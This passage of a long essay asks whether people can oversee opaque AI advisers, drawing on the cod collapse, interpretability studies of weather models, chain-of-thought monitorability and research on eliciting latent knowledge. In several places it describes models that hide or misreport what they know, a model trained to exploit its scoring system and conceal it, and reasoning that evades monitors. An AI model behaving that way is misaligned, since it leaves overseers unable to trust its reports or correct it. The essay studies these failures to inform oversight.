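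The cod collapse resembles the invented fishery only in part. Shelton (2005), in *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, re-estimated the stock from research surveys alone and compared the result with estimates that also used catch rates. Catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years. But when he tried several other relationships between catch rate and stock, he found no evidence that the one the scientists had assumed was a significant factor in the collapse. This is strong evidence against the idea that one bad formula destroyed the cod. In the invented fishery, the power of 0.3 makes the fault unusually severe, and there are no surveys to offset it.

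The share of fish caught has also risen in real fisheries. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) found that the death rate from fishing increased as cod populations collapsed, until very few fish were left, and concluded that fishing caused the declines. Other researchers attribute more of the decline to changes in the ocean.

### What readability did for the cod

The cod models were not inscrutable. Any competent scientist could read the equations, and this plainly did not prevent the collapse.

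Being able to inspect the cod assessment did help people find out what had gone wrong. Shelton could remove the commercial catch rates and see how much the estimates changed. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, examined the explanation that natural deaths had suddenly increased. They traced it to an assumption that survey errors are independent from one age group to the next. That assumption was open to question, because a survey that misses the fish in one year may well miss all ages at once, so they built a statistical model to test the explanation. The learning system in the invented fishery does something similar when it accounts for a falling index by changing its estimate of births or deaths. People could object to the assumption about the cod because it was written down, but in the learning system the same assumption might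 exist only as a pattern across millions of parameters.

But these corrections came after the fishery had closed. Scientists can read every line of a model and still get a wrong answer from misleading data, and they may need years to agree on which data were misleading. Even when the answer is correct, ministers don't have to act on it. Hutchings (2022), in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries*, recalls troubling questions about political influence on the advice about northern cod. Shelton (2007), in *The weakening role of science in the management of groundfish*, found that the link between science and decisions in eastern Canada's groundfish fisheries had weakened over two decades.

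A learning system might even have done better in one respect. If it had received full survey results as well as catch rates, it could have discovered that the two did not move in proportion, instead of relying on a relationship that scientists had assumed. But it would have needed the surveys to continue, and a government that trusted its forecasts might have been tempted to cut the survey ships to save money.

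Readability was not enough to protect the cod. It let people identify particular errors and debate them in public, but this came too late to save the fishery, though it is valuable for managing later ones.

### Learning on purpose

Adaptive management was meant to solve this kind of problem by treating decisions about nature as opportunities to learn. In its passive form, managers choose whatever currently seems best and learn from the result, while in its active form they choose some actions partly to learn from them. Chapman and colleagues describe three American cases (the Tallapoosa flows, the duck quotas, and a proposal for horseshoe crab harvests in Delaware Bay) and classify the learning in all of them as passive.

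The crab case shows how orderly such learning can be. Red knots, a migratory shorebird, declined steeply after fishermen began taking more crabs, and the proposal uses two competing models of how the harvest affects the birds. New data shift belief between the models by Bayes' rule:

new belief in A ∝ old belief in A × probability that A gave to what happened

Suppose managers start by weighting the two models equally. Model A puts the chance of a decline this year at 70% and model B puts it at 30%. If the birds decline, the weights become 70% for A and 30% for B. Anyone can see what changed and why, and can object that both models leave something out.

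Nobody states a hypothesis before the adviser's weekly update or sets up a comparison, so people may learn nothing from how the adviser adapts.

An experiment could expose the mistake in the invented fishery. Suppose managers close it in year 1, when the true stock is 50. The system estimates the stock at 81 and forecasts 102 for the following year. The stock rises to about 63, and the index shows 87. The forecast is wrong by about 15, compared with 4 if fishing had continued, so the error is much harder to dismiss as a slightly bad year for breeding. The experiment means giving up one year's catch, but if the managers' suspicion is wrong, the fish are still there.

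To find out by trial how small a stock can get before it stops recovering, someone has to make it that small, which could be disastrous. A program that learns by reinforcement routinely tries unfamiliar actions. This does no harm in a simulation, because engineers can restart it. Chapman and colleagues therefore point to methods that restrict exploration to actions unlikely to lead to very bad states, and to others that hand the decision to a human expert when the program's uncertainty is high.

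These precautions are sensible, but they depend on the program's own estimate of what is dangerous or uncertain. In year 5 of the invented fishery, the system estimates that there are 55 fish when there are 14. A quota of 11 appears safe by that estimate, and the system's recent forecasts have given little sign of the error. A limit that people set independently, such as a minimum survey count below which all fishing stops, would not be affected by this error.

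Chapman and colleagues also ask how anyone can meaningfully oversee the policies of a program that keeps learning as it acts, and whether anyone is at fault when its trial and error leads to bad results. As updates accumulate, approval of one version becomes a weaker basis for trusting later ones. Experiments would make the program even harder to oversee, unless officials knew about them in advance. If it were draining a reservoir, hydrologists who already could not tell its mistakes from its good ideas would also have to consider whether it was running an experiment.

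## How much of the reasoning can people now read?

Researchers can now identify some of the information inside a learned weather model, such as the position of a hurricane. They can also make a forecast storm stronger or weaker by changing a few numbers inside the network. But nobody can yet follow a whole forecast from the measurements to the result. The field that attempts this, mechanistic interpretability, developed mainly through work on language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (April 2026) noted that researchers had not yet applied it extensively to weather.

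### Tracing an output to its inputs

Attribution methods work out which inputs an output depended on. The simplest one calculates, for every input,

sensitivity = change in the output ÷ small change in that input

Suppose the adviser recommends releasing 900 cubic metres of water per second, and would recommend 910 if the snow upstream were a centimetre deeper. Its sensitivity to snow depth is 10 cubic metres per second per centimetre. Higgs (2026) points out that the method for calculating sensitivities is closely related to one that forecasters use with physical models. Scientists can therefore map the sensitivities of both kinds of model and compare the maps. Richards (2025) recommends this comparison as a direct check on whether a learned model has picked up real physical relationships. CW3E's *Are AI weather models learning atmospheric physics?* (2025) describes such a study of the cyclone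 Xynthia.

*Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (Kasteleyn and Lucic, 2026) applies a related method to a small version of Aurora, Microsoft's weather model. The method starts from the network's internal numbers for Europe and works backwards, dividing the credit among the inputs at each step. For the Great Storm of 1987, most of the credit went to the head of the storm and its fronts. Kasteleyn and Lucic then blanked out the 1% of input points with the most credit. This changed the forecast 3.31 times as much as blanking out a random 1%, measured by squared differences. The method had therefore found inputs that mattered, but random points are a weak comparison because many would lie far from the storm. The test also covers only one storm.

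Attribution shows which inputs influenced an answer but not how the network used them. A map that highlighted one snow gauge would look the same whether the adviser had learned that thin snow means a low river or only that the gauge happened to break in dry years. Sensitivities also describe the effects of small changes, so they are a poor guide to how the adviser would respond to a drought far worse than this year's.

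### Testing for a known quantity

A probe is a small program for reading a particular fact from a network's internal numbers. It usually takes a weighted sum of the numbers and turns it into a probability. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the numbers contain the fact.

Richards and Balan (2025), in *Physical Consistency of Aurora's Encoder*, trained probes on the first stage of Aurora, which converts weather data into internal numbers. One probe distinguished land from sea with 99.9% accuracy, though this is less impressive because Aurora receives a map of land and sea as an input.

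The probe missed a larger share of cases when the heat was more extreme. It found 95% of cases for temperatures in roughly the hottest quarter of the usual range, but only 80% for the hottest hundredth. Its overall accuracy still rose from 96% to 99%, because such heat is so rare that a probe that never flagged anything would also be right nearly all the time. A ministry that checked only accuracy would conclude that the network represented the worst heat best. The weakness may lie partly in the probe, which had fewer examples of rare heat to learn from, and all the data came from two and a half days in July 2024.

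Kasteleyn and Lucic looked for broader patterns in Aurora's numbers. Winter and summer separated clearly, but stormy and calm days overlapped. They had only 17 stormy days, so they could easily have missed a weaker pattern.

Finding a fact inside a network doesn't show that the network uses it. People can also probe only for facts they have already thought of. Hydrologists could probe the adviser for soil moisture or snow depth, but not for the unnamed quantity that predicts harvests so well.

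### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder can find patterns that nobody specified in advance. It is a second network that rewrites the first network's activity as a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features:

activity ≈ baseline + a₁ × feature 1 + a₂ × feature 2 + …

*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) applied this method to GraphCast. GraphCast works on a mesh of 40,962 points around the globe and holds 512 numbers at each point, which it revises in 16 layers. The paper concentrated on the eighth layer. Its autoencoder had 4,096 features but could use only 32 at any one point, so each feature it used had to capture much of the information there.

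One feature became active around tropical cyclones in every major ocean basin and followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida. Its F1 score was 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best of the original 512 numbers. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a feature's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. The improvement is large, given that the labels marked a cyclone at only about one mesh point in 10,000, but a score of 0.48 still means many misses or false alarms.

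Two other features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which GraphCast neither receives nor predicts. The model may have inferred the ice from its effects on the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette call this only a correlation, and one of their checks supports that caution. When they repeated the analysis on a GraphCast with random parameters, which had learned nothing, they still found features with daily and yearly rhythms that were already in the weather data.

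Researchers failed to find a feature in GraphCast for atmospheric blocking, in which a stalled weather system holds the same conditions over a region for days or weeks. The best score was 0.1. This would be a serious gap in a system that advises on water, since blocking can bring drought and severe heat. GraphCast may represent blocking in a way that no single feature captures, or it may not represent it as a distinct thing.

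The list of features an autoencoder finds also depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training. For *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five autoencoders on the same layer of GraphCast, each starting from different random numbers. Each produced a different set of features, and the best match for cyclone position scored from 0.35 to 0.51. The overall arrangement was more stable. In all five, several features carried information about a cyclone's position, and some of them also matched the shape of its pressure field. In the autoencoder they studied most closely, the relation to position was spread over the equivalent of about 19 features, and the relation to intensity over about 700. A forecaster could watch one feature to see roughly where GraphCast places a storm, but would have no similarly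 simple way to see its strength.

### Changing a feature on purpose

Researchers test whether a feature affects a forecast by changing it and letting the forecast continue. MacMillan and Ouellette ran ten-day forecasts of Hurricane Ida while strengthening or weakening the cyclone feature by 5%, 10% or 50% at every step. The hurricane grew stronger or weaker with the feature, usually on much the same path. Except at the extremes, wind and pressure stayed in the physical balance that FourCastNet's cyclones violate. The 50% increase produced a runaway storm that made no physical sense.

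This is much better evidence than a matching map, because it shows that the feature affects the forecast. It may still make the feature look more meaningful than it is, because, as MacMillan and Ouellette acknowledge, the later layers may have corrected an artificial change. The storm would then look sensible partly because of those corrections and partly because of what the feature means.

Gu and Last (2026), in *Auditing Learned Dynamics in Weather Models*, ran similar experiments on seven rapidly intensifying cyclones, which GraphCast tends to make too weak. Removing the extra activity from a feature associated with convection, the rising of moist air, typically reduced the storms' deepening by 2.5 hectopascals. Doing the same to a feature associated with spinning air near the surface typically reduced it by 3.0 hectopascals. Doing so to unrelated features that were active about as often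 made almost no difference.

Amplifying the features could also improve a forecast. With the best setting for each storm, the convection feature cut the pressure error by a median of 51%. But a forecaster cannot know the best setting until the storm is over. Gu and Last therefore also chose each storm's setting from the other six storms, and compared the results with a standard statistical correction:

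| Forecast | Median pressure error (hectopascals) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 6.4 |
| Convection feature amplified | 7.4 |
| Spin feature amplified | 2.5 |
| Standard statistical correction | 2.3 |

The convection feature now made the forecast worse. The spin feature helped a great deal, but no more than a method that requires no knowledge of the network's inner workings. These errors are also measured against ERA5, which underestimates the depth of such storms by more than 40 hectopascals.

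Gu and Last's most troubling result for the threat model concerns a feature that does not represent weather. MacMillan and Ouellette had found features tied to GraphCast's mesh and considered them spurious. When Gu and Last shifted the world's weather sideways, for example by 90 degrees of longitude, one such feature stayed active at the same mesh points. Removing it raised the two-day forecast error in a standard measure of the atmosphere by 19%, while removing a feature of similar extent that was tied to land made almost no difference. Many other mesh features mattered less, so this one may be unusual, but it is a real counterpart to the adviser's nameless harvest predictor.

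### What stays unexplained

The share of GraphCast's activity that an autoencoder reproduces would be a misleading measure of how much of the model people understand, because an autoencoder might reproduce nearly all of that activity using features that nobody can name. MacMillan and Ouellette discuss only about a dozen of their 4,096 features individually. They also left out the numbers that GraphCast holds on the 327,660 connections between mesh points. Whenever they changed a feature, they added back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce, so that the forecast would still work.

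Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, followed forecasts through three networks, GraphCast, Aurora and ArchesWeather. After each layer, they translated the internal numbers into the form expected by the network's last stage, which that stage then turned into an ordinary weather map. In all three networks, large patterns changed first and finer details later. Much of the forecast was present before the main layers ran. For the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, a standard guide to large weather systems, GraphCast's first and last stages alone produced a pattern of change that correlated at 0.82 with the full forecast's.

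This method comes closest to reading a forecast step by step, but it shows only the result at each step, not the reason for it. Officials might watch the adviser's recommendation rise from 700 cubic metres per second to 850 and then to 900, and still not know why.

Weather also suits these tools because scientists have the equations and decades of labeled storms to compare with a network's features. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, had less success with Walrus, a model trained on 19 kinds of physical system, from astrophysics to ordinary fluids. In a simple case, layers of fluid sliding past each other, they ranked 22,528 features by how closely each followed the amount of swirling. The best one followed it well, but about a tenth of all the features passed the test for significance, so passing meant little. Features that seemed to have a clear role could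 behave completely differently one time step later. A system that advised on both rivers and grain prices would probably be even harder to interpret, because economists have no equations for grain markets as reliable as those for fluids.

### Advisers that write out their reasoning

An adviser built on a language model can write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before it answers. Hydrologists could read these steps to see how snow, reservoir levels and planting dates were considered, but this would help only if the steps described what had produced the recommendation. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it does this.

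Engineers can test whether the written reasoning leaves something out by changing an input that should not affect the recommendation. Suppose they add a note to the adviser's data that the minister would like a large release. If the recommendation rises from 600 to 900 and the written reasoning still mentions only snow, it has left out what changed the answer.

OpenAI uses a looser standard, monitorability, which is roughly how well a reader of the chain of thought can detect what a model is doing. It released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September 2026. The model card, as quoted by The Stack, reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. The drop relative to GPT-5.6 Sol was significant at most output lengths.

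OpenAI says its finding that models like Astra could evade monitoring comes largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. Those tests don't establish what the model does without such instructions, such as when a ministry asks about a dam. OpenAI has found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and thinks the risk of evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions overall. But a ministry that had relied on reading the older model's reasoning would still have a weaker check after upgrading, even if the advice improved.

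Reading a model's chain of thought was never a secure check. According to Gizmodo, a 2025 paper by several OpenAI researchers and others described this kind of monitoring as valuable but "fragile". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was a co-author. One reason is that designers can build models that do more of their reasoning outside the text. A looped model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can reason more without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's use of this design in Astra alarmed several safety experts, mainly because they expected other companies to copy it and take it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

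Another approach is to examine a language model's internal activity as well as its text. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a tool for this, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It identifies concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it writes them, by measuring how a given piece of internal activity affects later output, averaged over many contexts (Bownds, 2026, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*). Gurnee and colleagues argue that these concepts form a workspace that the model can report on and use for deliberate reasoning, much as some neuroscientists describe conscious access in the brain. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model.

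A tool like this could help to check the adviser's written reasoning. If the adviser wrote about snow while the lens picked up the minister's wishes, officials would have good reason to ask further questions. But Gurnee and colleagues report that most of a model's processing happens outside the workspace. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, an invited commentary by the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), places the reportable part within a band of the model's middle layers. Because the lens works through the model's words, it would probably help little with the adviser's nameless harvest predictor.

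### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can sometimes learn a concept that they did not have before. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach people such concepts from AlphaZero, a chess system that became stronger than any human by learning only from games against itself. They extracted concepts from its network that appeared to go beyond existing chess knowledge, and represented each one with prototype positions in which it matters. All four of the top grandmasters they worked with got better at solving such positions.

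Berliner and Day got nothing like this from Thompson's chess table, which held correct moves but no concepts. The grandmasters' progress is the best evidence that people can come to understand a network's unfamiliar concepts. It suggests that people may eventually understand some systems that now seem inscrutable.

Four grandmasters are a very small sample, and they are among the best in the world at learning chess. Their better scores on selected positions do not show that they won more games or could have explained any given AlphaZero move. Chess also made the teaching easier, because a strong program can judge a student's answer within seconds. Hydrologists who learned a new concept from the adviser might have to wait until the next drought to find out whether they had understood it, or whether it was true.

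If a ministry's hydrologists could learn the adviser's most useful concepts, the ministry could again produce a second figure of its own. It would only need to understand enough of the recommendations to recognize some of the bad ones.

### After the next update

The studies of GraphCast and Aurora described here all examined networks whose parameters were fixed during the analysis. An explanation of the adviser, like a test of it, would apply to only one week's version. If somebody had kept a copy of that version, the explanation could still help an inquiry find out why it recommended draining the reservoir.

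Some evidence suggests that the broad outline survives further training. Beylich and colleagues compared the standard GraphCast with a version trained further on more recent forecasting data and found qualitatively consistent results, though they made some of the comparisons for a single date. But that outline, the order in which a network fills in large and small patterns, is very general, and the label on a particular feature could be much less durable. Baiman, Mahesh and Barnes (2026), in *Watch an AI Weather Model Learn (and Unlearn) Tropical Cyclones*, study a weather model that gained and then lost its grasp of cyclones. A feature labeled "cyclone" at one point in such a model's training might mean something else later.

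To check for such changes, it would be better to keep the old autoencoder and repeat the old experiments on the new version of the adviser than to train a new autoencoder after each update. A new autoencoder would produce a different list of features even if the adviser had not changed, as Liu and colleagues' five autoencoders show. Engineers might label 100 features in January, then alter each one every week and see whether it still had the expected effect. If 2% of the remaining labels failed each week, half would be gone after about 34 weeks. The 2% rate is invented, and the studies of fixed networks cannot supply a real one. Without a real rate, nobody could say whether an explanation of the adviser would remain accurate for years or only for days.

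Replacing the failed labels would also take work. MacMillan and Ouellette trained on records from 1979 to 2019, and their autoencoders needed at least 20 years of data before they stopped improving. If the ministry paid for enough computers, it could repeat the training overnight, but people would still have to work out what the new features meant.

Knowledge about the river itself would last longer. If the hydrologists had found through the adviser that dry soil in one district gives early warning of a poor harvest in another, and had confirmed it with their own measurements, they could keep using that knowledge whatever happened to the network on Sunday.

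## Could the system be trained to tell people what it knows?

Hydrologists who cannot read the adviser's parameters could ask it questions instead, and engineers could train it to answer. But the adviser might forecast its instruments' readings perfectly, contain information that those readings are misleading, and still give a reassuring answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the problem of getting a system to report such information.

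### The vault and the aquifer

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. A program operates the vault's machinery, and the owner watches through a camera. One part of the program, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. The program searches through many series of actions and carries out the one whose forecast footage people would rate best. Many of these series are too complicated for the owner to follow. A series that swapped the diamond for a convincing fake would score as well as one that stopped a thief, because the camera would show a diamond either way.

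To forecast that footage correctly, the predictor must have taken the swap into account. Christiano and colleagues say that it "knows" about the swap. They do not formally define knowledge, but look for a quantity in the predictor's calculation that tracks the fact and improves its forecasts. They propose adding a second component, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal numbers and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

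Now suppose the adviser plans the pumping from a coastal aquifer whose only gauges measure the water level. As farms pump out fresh water, seawater replaces it underground, so the gauges read close to normal, but in five years the water will be too salty for crops. The adviser also forecasts harvests, which salt will reduce, so tracking the salt makes its forecasts more accurate. Its harvest forecasts for the district have dropped a little, but officials blame the heat. If salt affected nothing that the adviser forecasts, the adviser might have no knowledge of it to elicit.

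### Two reporters with the same score

Engineers can train the reporter only on questions that people can already answer. They would choose aquifers that hydrologists understand well and adjust the reporter until its answers match the hydrologists' answers. They would then hope that it also answers correctly about aquifers the hydrologists do not understand.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would do equally well in this training. The direct translator finds whatever inside the predictor tracks the salt and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a hydrologist would conclude from the available readings and gives that answer.

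| Coastal aquifer | Hydrologists' answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels normal, test wells fresh | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Levels falling fast | Failing | Failing | Failing |
| Levels normal, test wells salty | Failing | Failing | Failing |
| Levels normal, salt where nobody has drilled | Safe | Failing | Safe |

Nobody can supply the right answer for the last row, so engineers have to train on cases like the other three. Both reporters get all of those right, so more cases of the same kind would not help tell them apart. If the hydrologists sometimes make mistakes, training favors the wrong reporter. For example, if they misjudge 2 cases in 100, the human simulator copies the mistakes and scores 100 against their labels, while the direct translator scores 98.

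*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves versions of both points. If the evaluator's mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn, any system that does as well as possible in training will simulate the evaluator. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training that looks only at behavior may still produce a system that simulates the evaluator. The title somewhat overstates the result, which is that such training cannot guarantee an honest reporter. It might still produce one, and the theorem does not establish how likely this is.

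### Concepts that change every Sunday

The direct translator has to map the predictor's quantities to human words. This can be simple. If the vault's predictor tracks what is at every point in the room, the translator can search those points for a diamond. Christiano and colleagues worry most about cases in which the predictor's quantities match no human concept, like the adviser's nameless harvest predictor. If the adviser represented salt only as one ingredient in many such quantities, the translator would have to reconstruct "salty" from all of them.

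Friedl and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. They ask what would count as an honest answer to a question about something absent from the system's model. Their negative result therefore holds in the easier case of shared concepts.

Weekly updates would make translation even harder. Christiano and colleagues point out that a direct translator fits one predictor, and many changes to that predictor would turn the translator's answers into gibberish. The human simulator needs only the readings, and a water level in meters means the same thing after every update. If engineers kept one reporter through a year of updates, a human simulator would therefore probably keep working longer than a direct translator. They could retrain the reporter every week, but they would be checking it against the same hydrologists'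 answers, which cannot be used to tell a translator from a simulator.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test proposals in a game where a builder suggests a training method and a breaker describes a situation in which it would fail. They reject a method if they find one plausible failure, because they want a method that works however the predictor turns out. So their counterexamples do not show that a method would usually fail.

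One proposal is to train the reporter on answers from someone who knows more than the observers. In the vault example, a trusted person could operate the machinery, try to fool the observers, and then report what really happened. A ministry could similarly drill test wells, withhold the results from the reporter, and ask it about those aquifers. A reporter that imitated a hydrologist who had only level gauges would often be wrong.

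The breaker replies that the reporter could imitate a better hydrologist. Suppose there are a hundred known ways to fool the vault's camera. The operator uses number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. A reporter that checks all hundred will answer correctly every time in training, but it will miss tampering that relies on physics nobody has discovered. Similarly, the adviser's reporter might recognize every aquifer failure in the textbooks and miss a new kind.

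This remedy would be more useful to a ministry than the counterexample suggests. A reporter that never missed a known kind of failure would be much better than tired officials with one set of gauges. But it would be least reliable on plans that no hydrologist could have devised, and those are the plans people most need to ask about.

### A charge for computation

Another proposal starts from the work each reporter has to do. The human simulator must reproduce a hydrologist's reasoning for every question, whereas the direct translator can look up what the predictor has already worked out. Engineers could therefore train the reporter to minimize

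error of its answers + c × computation it uses

where c is the price they put on computation. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, the cheaper one wins.

Penalizing computation may stop working as the adviser grows. The computation needed to imitate a hydrologist depends on how complicated the hydrologist's reasoning is, not on the size of the adviser. Translation, however, may take more computation as the adviser grows and spreads each human concept over more quantities. To take invented numbers, suppose imitation always takes a million steps, while translation takes 10,000 in a small adviser and 10 million in a large one. The penalty then selects the direct translator in the small adviser and the human simulator in the large one, so a successful trial on a small system would not show that the method works on a large one.

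Christiano and colleagues consider this counterexample weaker than the others they had found by then. Some questions may be so hard to reason through that reusing the predictor's work still takes less computation, however large the predictor is. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. Friedl and colleagues, writing four and a half years later, still treat the problem as open.

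### Looking for beliefs without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without human judgments. Their method, contrast-consistent search, presents each question to a language model twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and records the internal numbers each time. It then looks for a probe that turns those numbers into two probabilities, p(yes) and p(no), and makes the following as small as possible:

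(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of the two)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its opposite add up to 1, as they should. The second term stops the probe from assigning a probability of one half to everything. The training uses no labels showing which answers are correct.

Across five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time on average, and the models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time. Probes trained on correct answers reached 83.7%. The researchers also tried to mislead the models by first showing them wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so UnifiedQA still contained information about the right answers when its output had become less accurate.

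Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that the search can just as easily find something other than what the system knows. A probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has more than ten words. If the probe sets p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 for questions longer than that, and the reverse for the rest, both terms are zero whatever the true answers are.

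The researchers also tested whether a real search would settle on such a probe. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy at telling favorable reviews from unfavorable ones fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and in many runs the probes identified the random word perfectly. In another test, the prompts described a character called Alice who gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes gave Alice's answers about companies, though they did well on other topics.

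Farquhar and colleagues admit that they don't know whether any probe tracked Alice's opinions. Their general argument does not depend on this, since a simulated person's beliefs are as consistent as anyone else's. A simulated hydrologist who is 90% sure that the aquifer is safe is also 10% sure that it isn't, so this consistency test cannot distinguish the human simulator from the direct translator. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a way to reduce the influence of prominent distractions. This method would probably handle an irrelevant word such as "Banana" more easily than a simulated expert.

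Probes trained on labeled examples have done better on models that researchers deliberately made untruthful in only some contexts. In those contexts, the best probe recovered 89% of the lost ability to separate true from false answers, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training. This is encouraging for the ministry, whose hydrologists could also label only the easier cases. But the researchers could measure how often the probe was wrong on the hard questions because they knew the answers, which the ministry would not.

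### Models that withhold facts

Some of the newest experiments use models that hide facts for reasons unrelated to research. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) studied models whose training taught them to suppress sensitive topics. Questioning one of them, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, uncovered 26% of the facts the researchers were looking for, and 73% after they trained it further to be honest. The extra training contained nothing about the suppressed topics, so the facts must already have been in the model. Some of the best methods seemed to work by damaging the model's ability to hide information, without directly encouraging honesty.

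*Split Personality Training* (2026) teaches a model a second, honest persona that reports on the model's own behavior. The researchers tried it on a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit its scoring system with certain tricks and to conceal them. The persona detected the tricks with 96% accuracy, and it often listed the specific ones even in an empty conversation. The researchers warn that the persona probably relies partly on shortcuts, because another model wrote its training examples.

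*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) addresses the problem of the two reporters more directly. It proposes telling a model during training how good the oversight is, and then asking for the answer that an ideal evaluator would reward. The ministry could mark judgments based on level gauges as weak oversight and judgments based on test wells as strong. But a reporter that learned from better and better hydrologists might still give the answer an extremely thorough hydrologist would give, instead of what the system knows, which is also the problem with better labels.

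The methods also look less impressive on a harder test. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), from October, describes a model trained to withhold what it knows about security flaws in computer code. The model resisted every elicitation method evaluated, though its makers do not claim it would resist all others. Its written reasoning did show signs of the withheld solution, so an investigator would still have had some evidence.

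### A system that only explains

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, would rather not build systems with their own goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part would suggest theories to account for the data, another would use them to answer questions, and both would track their uncertainty. Scientists could use it in research, and it could also check systems that do pursue goals. For instance, if the adviser recommended more pumping, the Scientist AI could estimate the chance that the wells would turn salty, and the ministry could refuse any plan for which that chance was above 5%.

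This would remove one source of danger in the vault, where the program searched for actions that would look good on camera. A Scientist AI would not search for actions, and it would have no plan of its own to protect by hiding bad news.

It would not automatically remove the human simulator, which arises without any motive, because imitating the evaluator scores well. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems like Scientist AI. That does not show that Bengio's proposal would fail, because the theorem concerns training that favors neither an honest system nor one that only behaves like it during training. Bengio and his colleagues want the design to make the system trustworthy. For the theorem not to apply, the design would have to favor honest answers in some way that does not depend on evaluators' approval.

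The ministry could also bring the search back by accident. If officials asked the Scientist AI about a thousand pumping plans and always chose the one with the lowest estimated risk, they would tend to pick plans whose risk it had underestimated, and so end up with a poor plan even though the system had reported its estimates honestly.

### Mistaken or misreporting

Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the world, and honest if it is the most probable answer according to the system's own model. In their example, a weather station's wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". If the system's model does not account for the jam and it answers "no wind" during a gale, it is honest but mistaken. If the model instead makes wind likely and the system still answers "no wind", it is misreporting.

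Suppose the adviser says the aquifer is safe, and five years later the wells are salty. If its model had put the chance of this at 10%, its answer was honest but wrong. If its model had put the chance at 80%, the adviser misreported its own estimate, even if it did not intend to deceive anyone. A test well can show that the answer was wrong, but not which of these happened.

If the adviser reports that the water is safe but forecasts harvests that make sense only with salty irrigation, it probably contains information about the salt. Hydrologists could also use aquifers where they have measured the salt to train a probe that reads the adviser's internal numbers. If the probe indicates salt in this aquifer while the adviser reports "safe", that is evidence of misreporting, particularly if changing those numbers also changes the harvest forecast.

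Engineers could try the method that worked on the censored model and train a copy of the adviser to be honest about unrelated subjects. If the adviser had called the aquifer "safe" and the copy called it "failing" without any new data on aquifers, the adviser had probably been misreporting. Engineers would also have to question the copy about aquifers they knew were fresh, in case the training had only made it more pessimistic.

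Even if all these checks found nothing, the ministry could not conclude that the adviser was merely mistaken, because the adviser might be as resistant to them as the model that withheld security flaws. The difference matters because better measurements can correct a mistaken adviser, but a misreporting one may use them to improve its forecasts and still tell officials that the water is safe. The system in the invented fishery was mistaken, so no method of questioning could have revealed the true number of fish.

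## Can a good record stand in for understanding?

Even if the hydrologists cannot follow the adviser's reasoning or rely on its answers to their questions, they still have its record of ten good years. People rely on many things they do not understand because those things have worked before, and a ministry could reasonably ask why dams should be different.

### Medicines nobody could explain

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have used lithium to steady patients' moods for half a century, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people think doctors should have withheld either drug until they could explain it.

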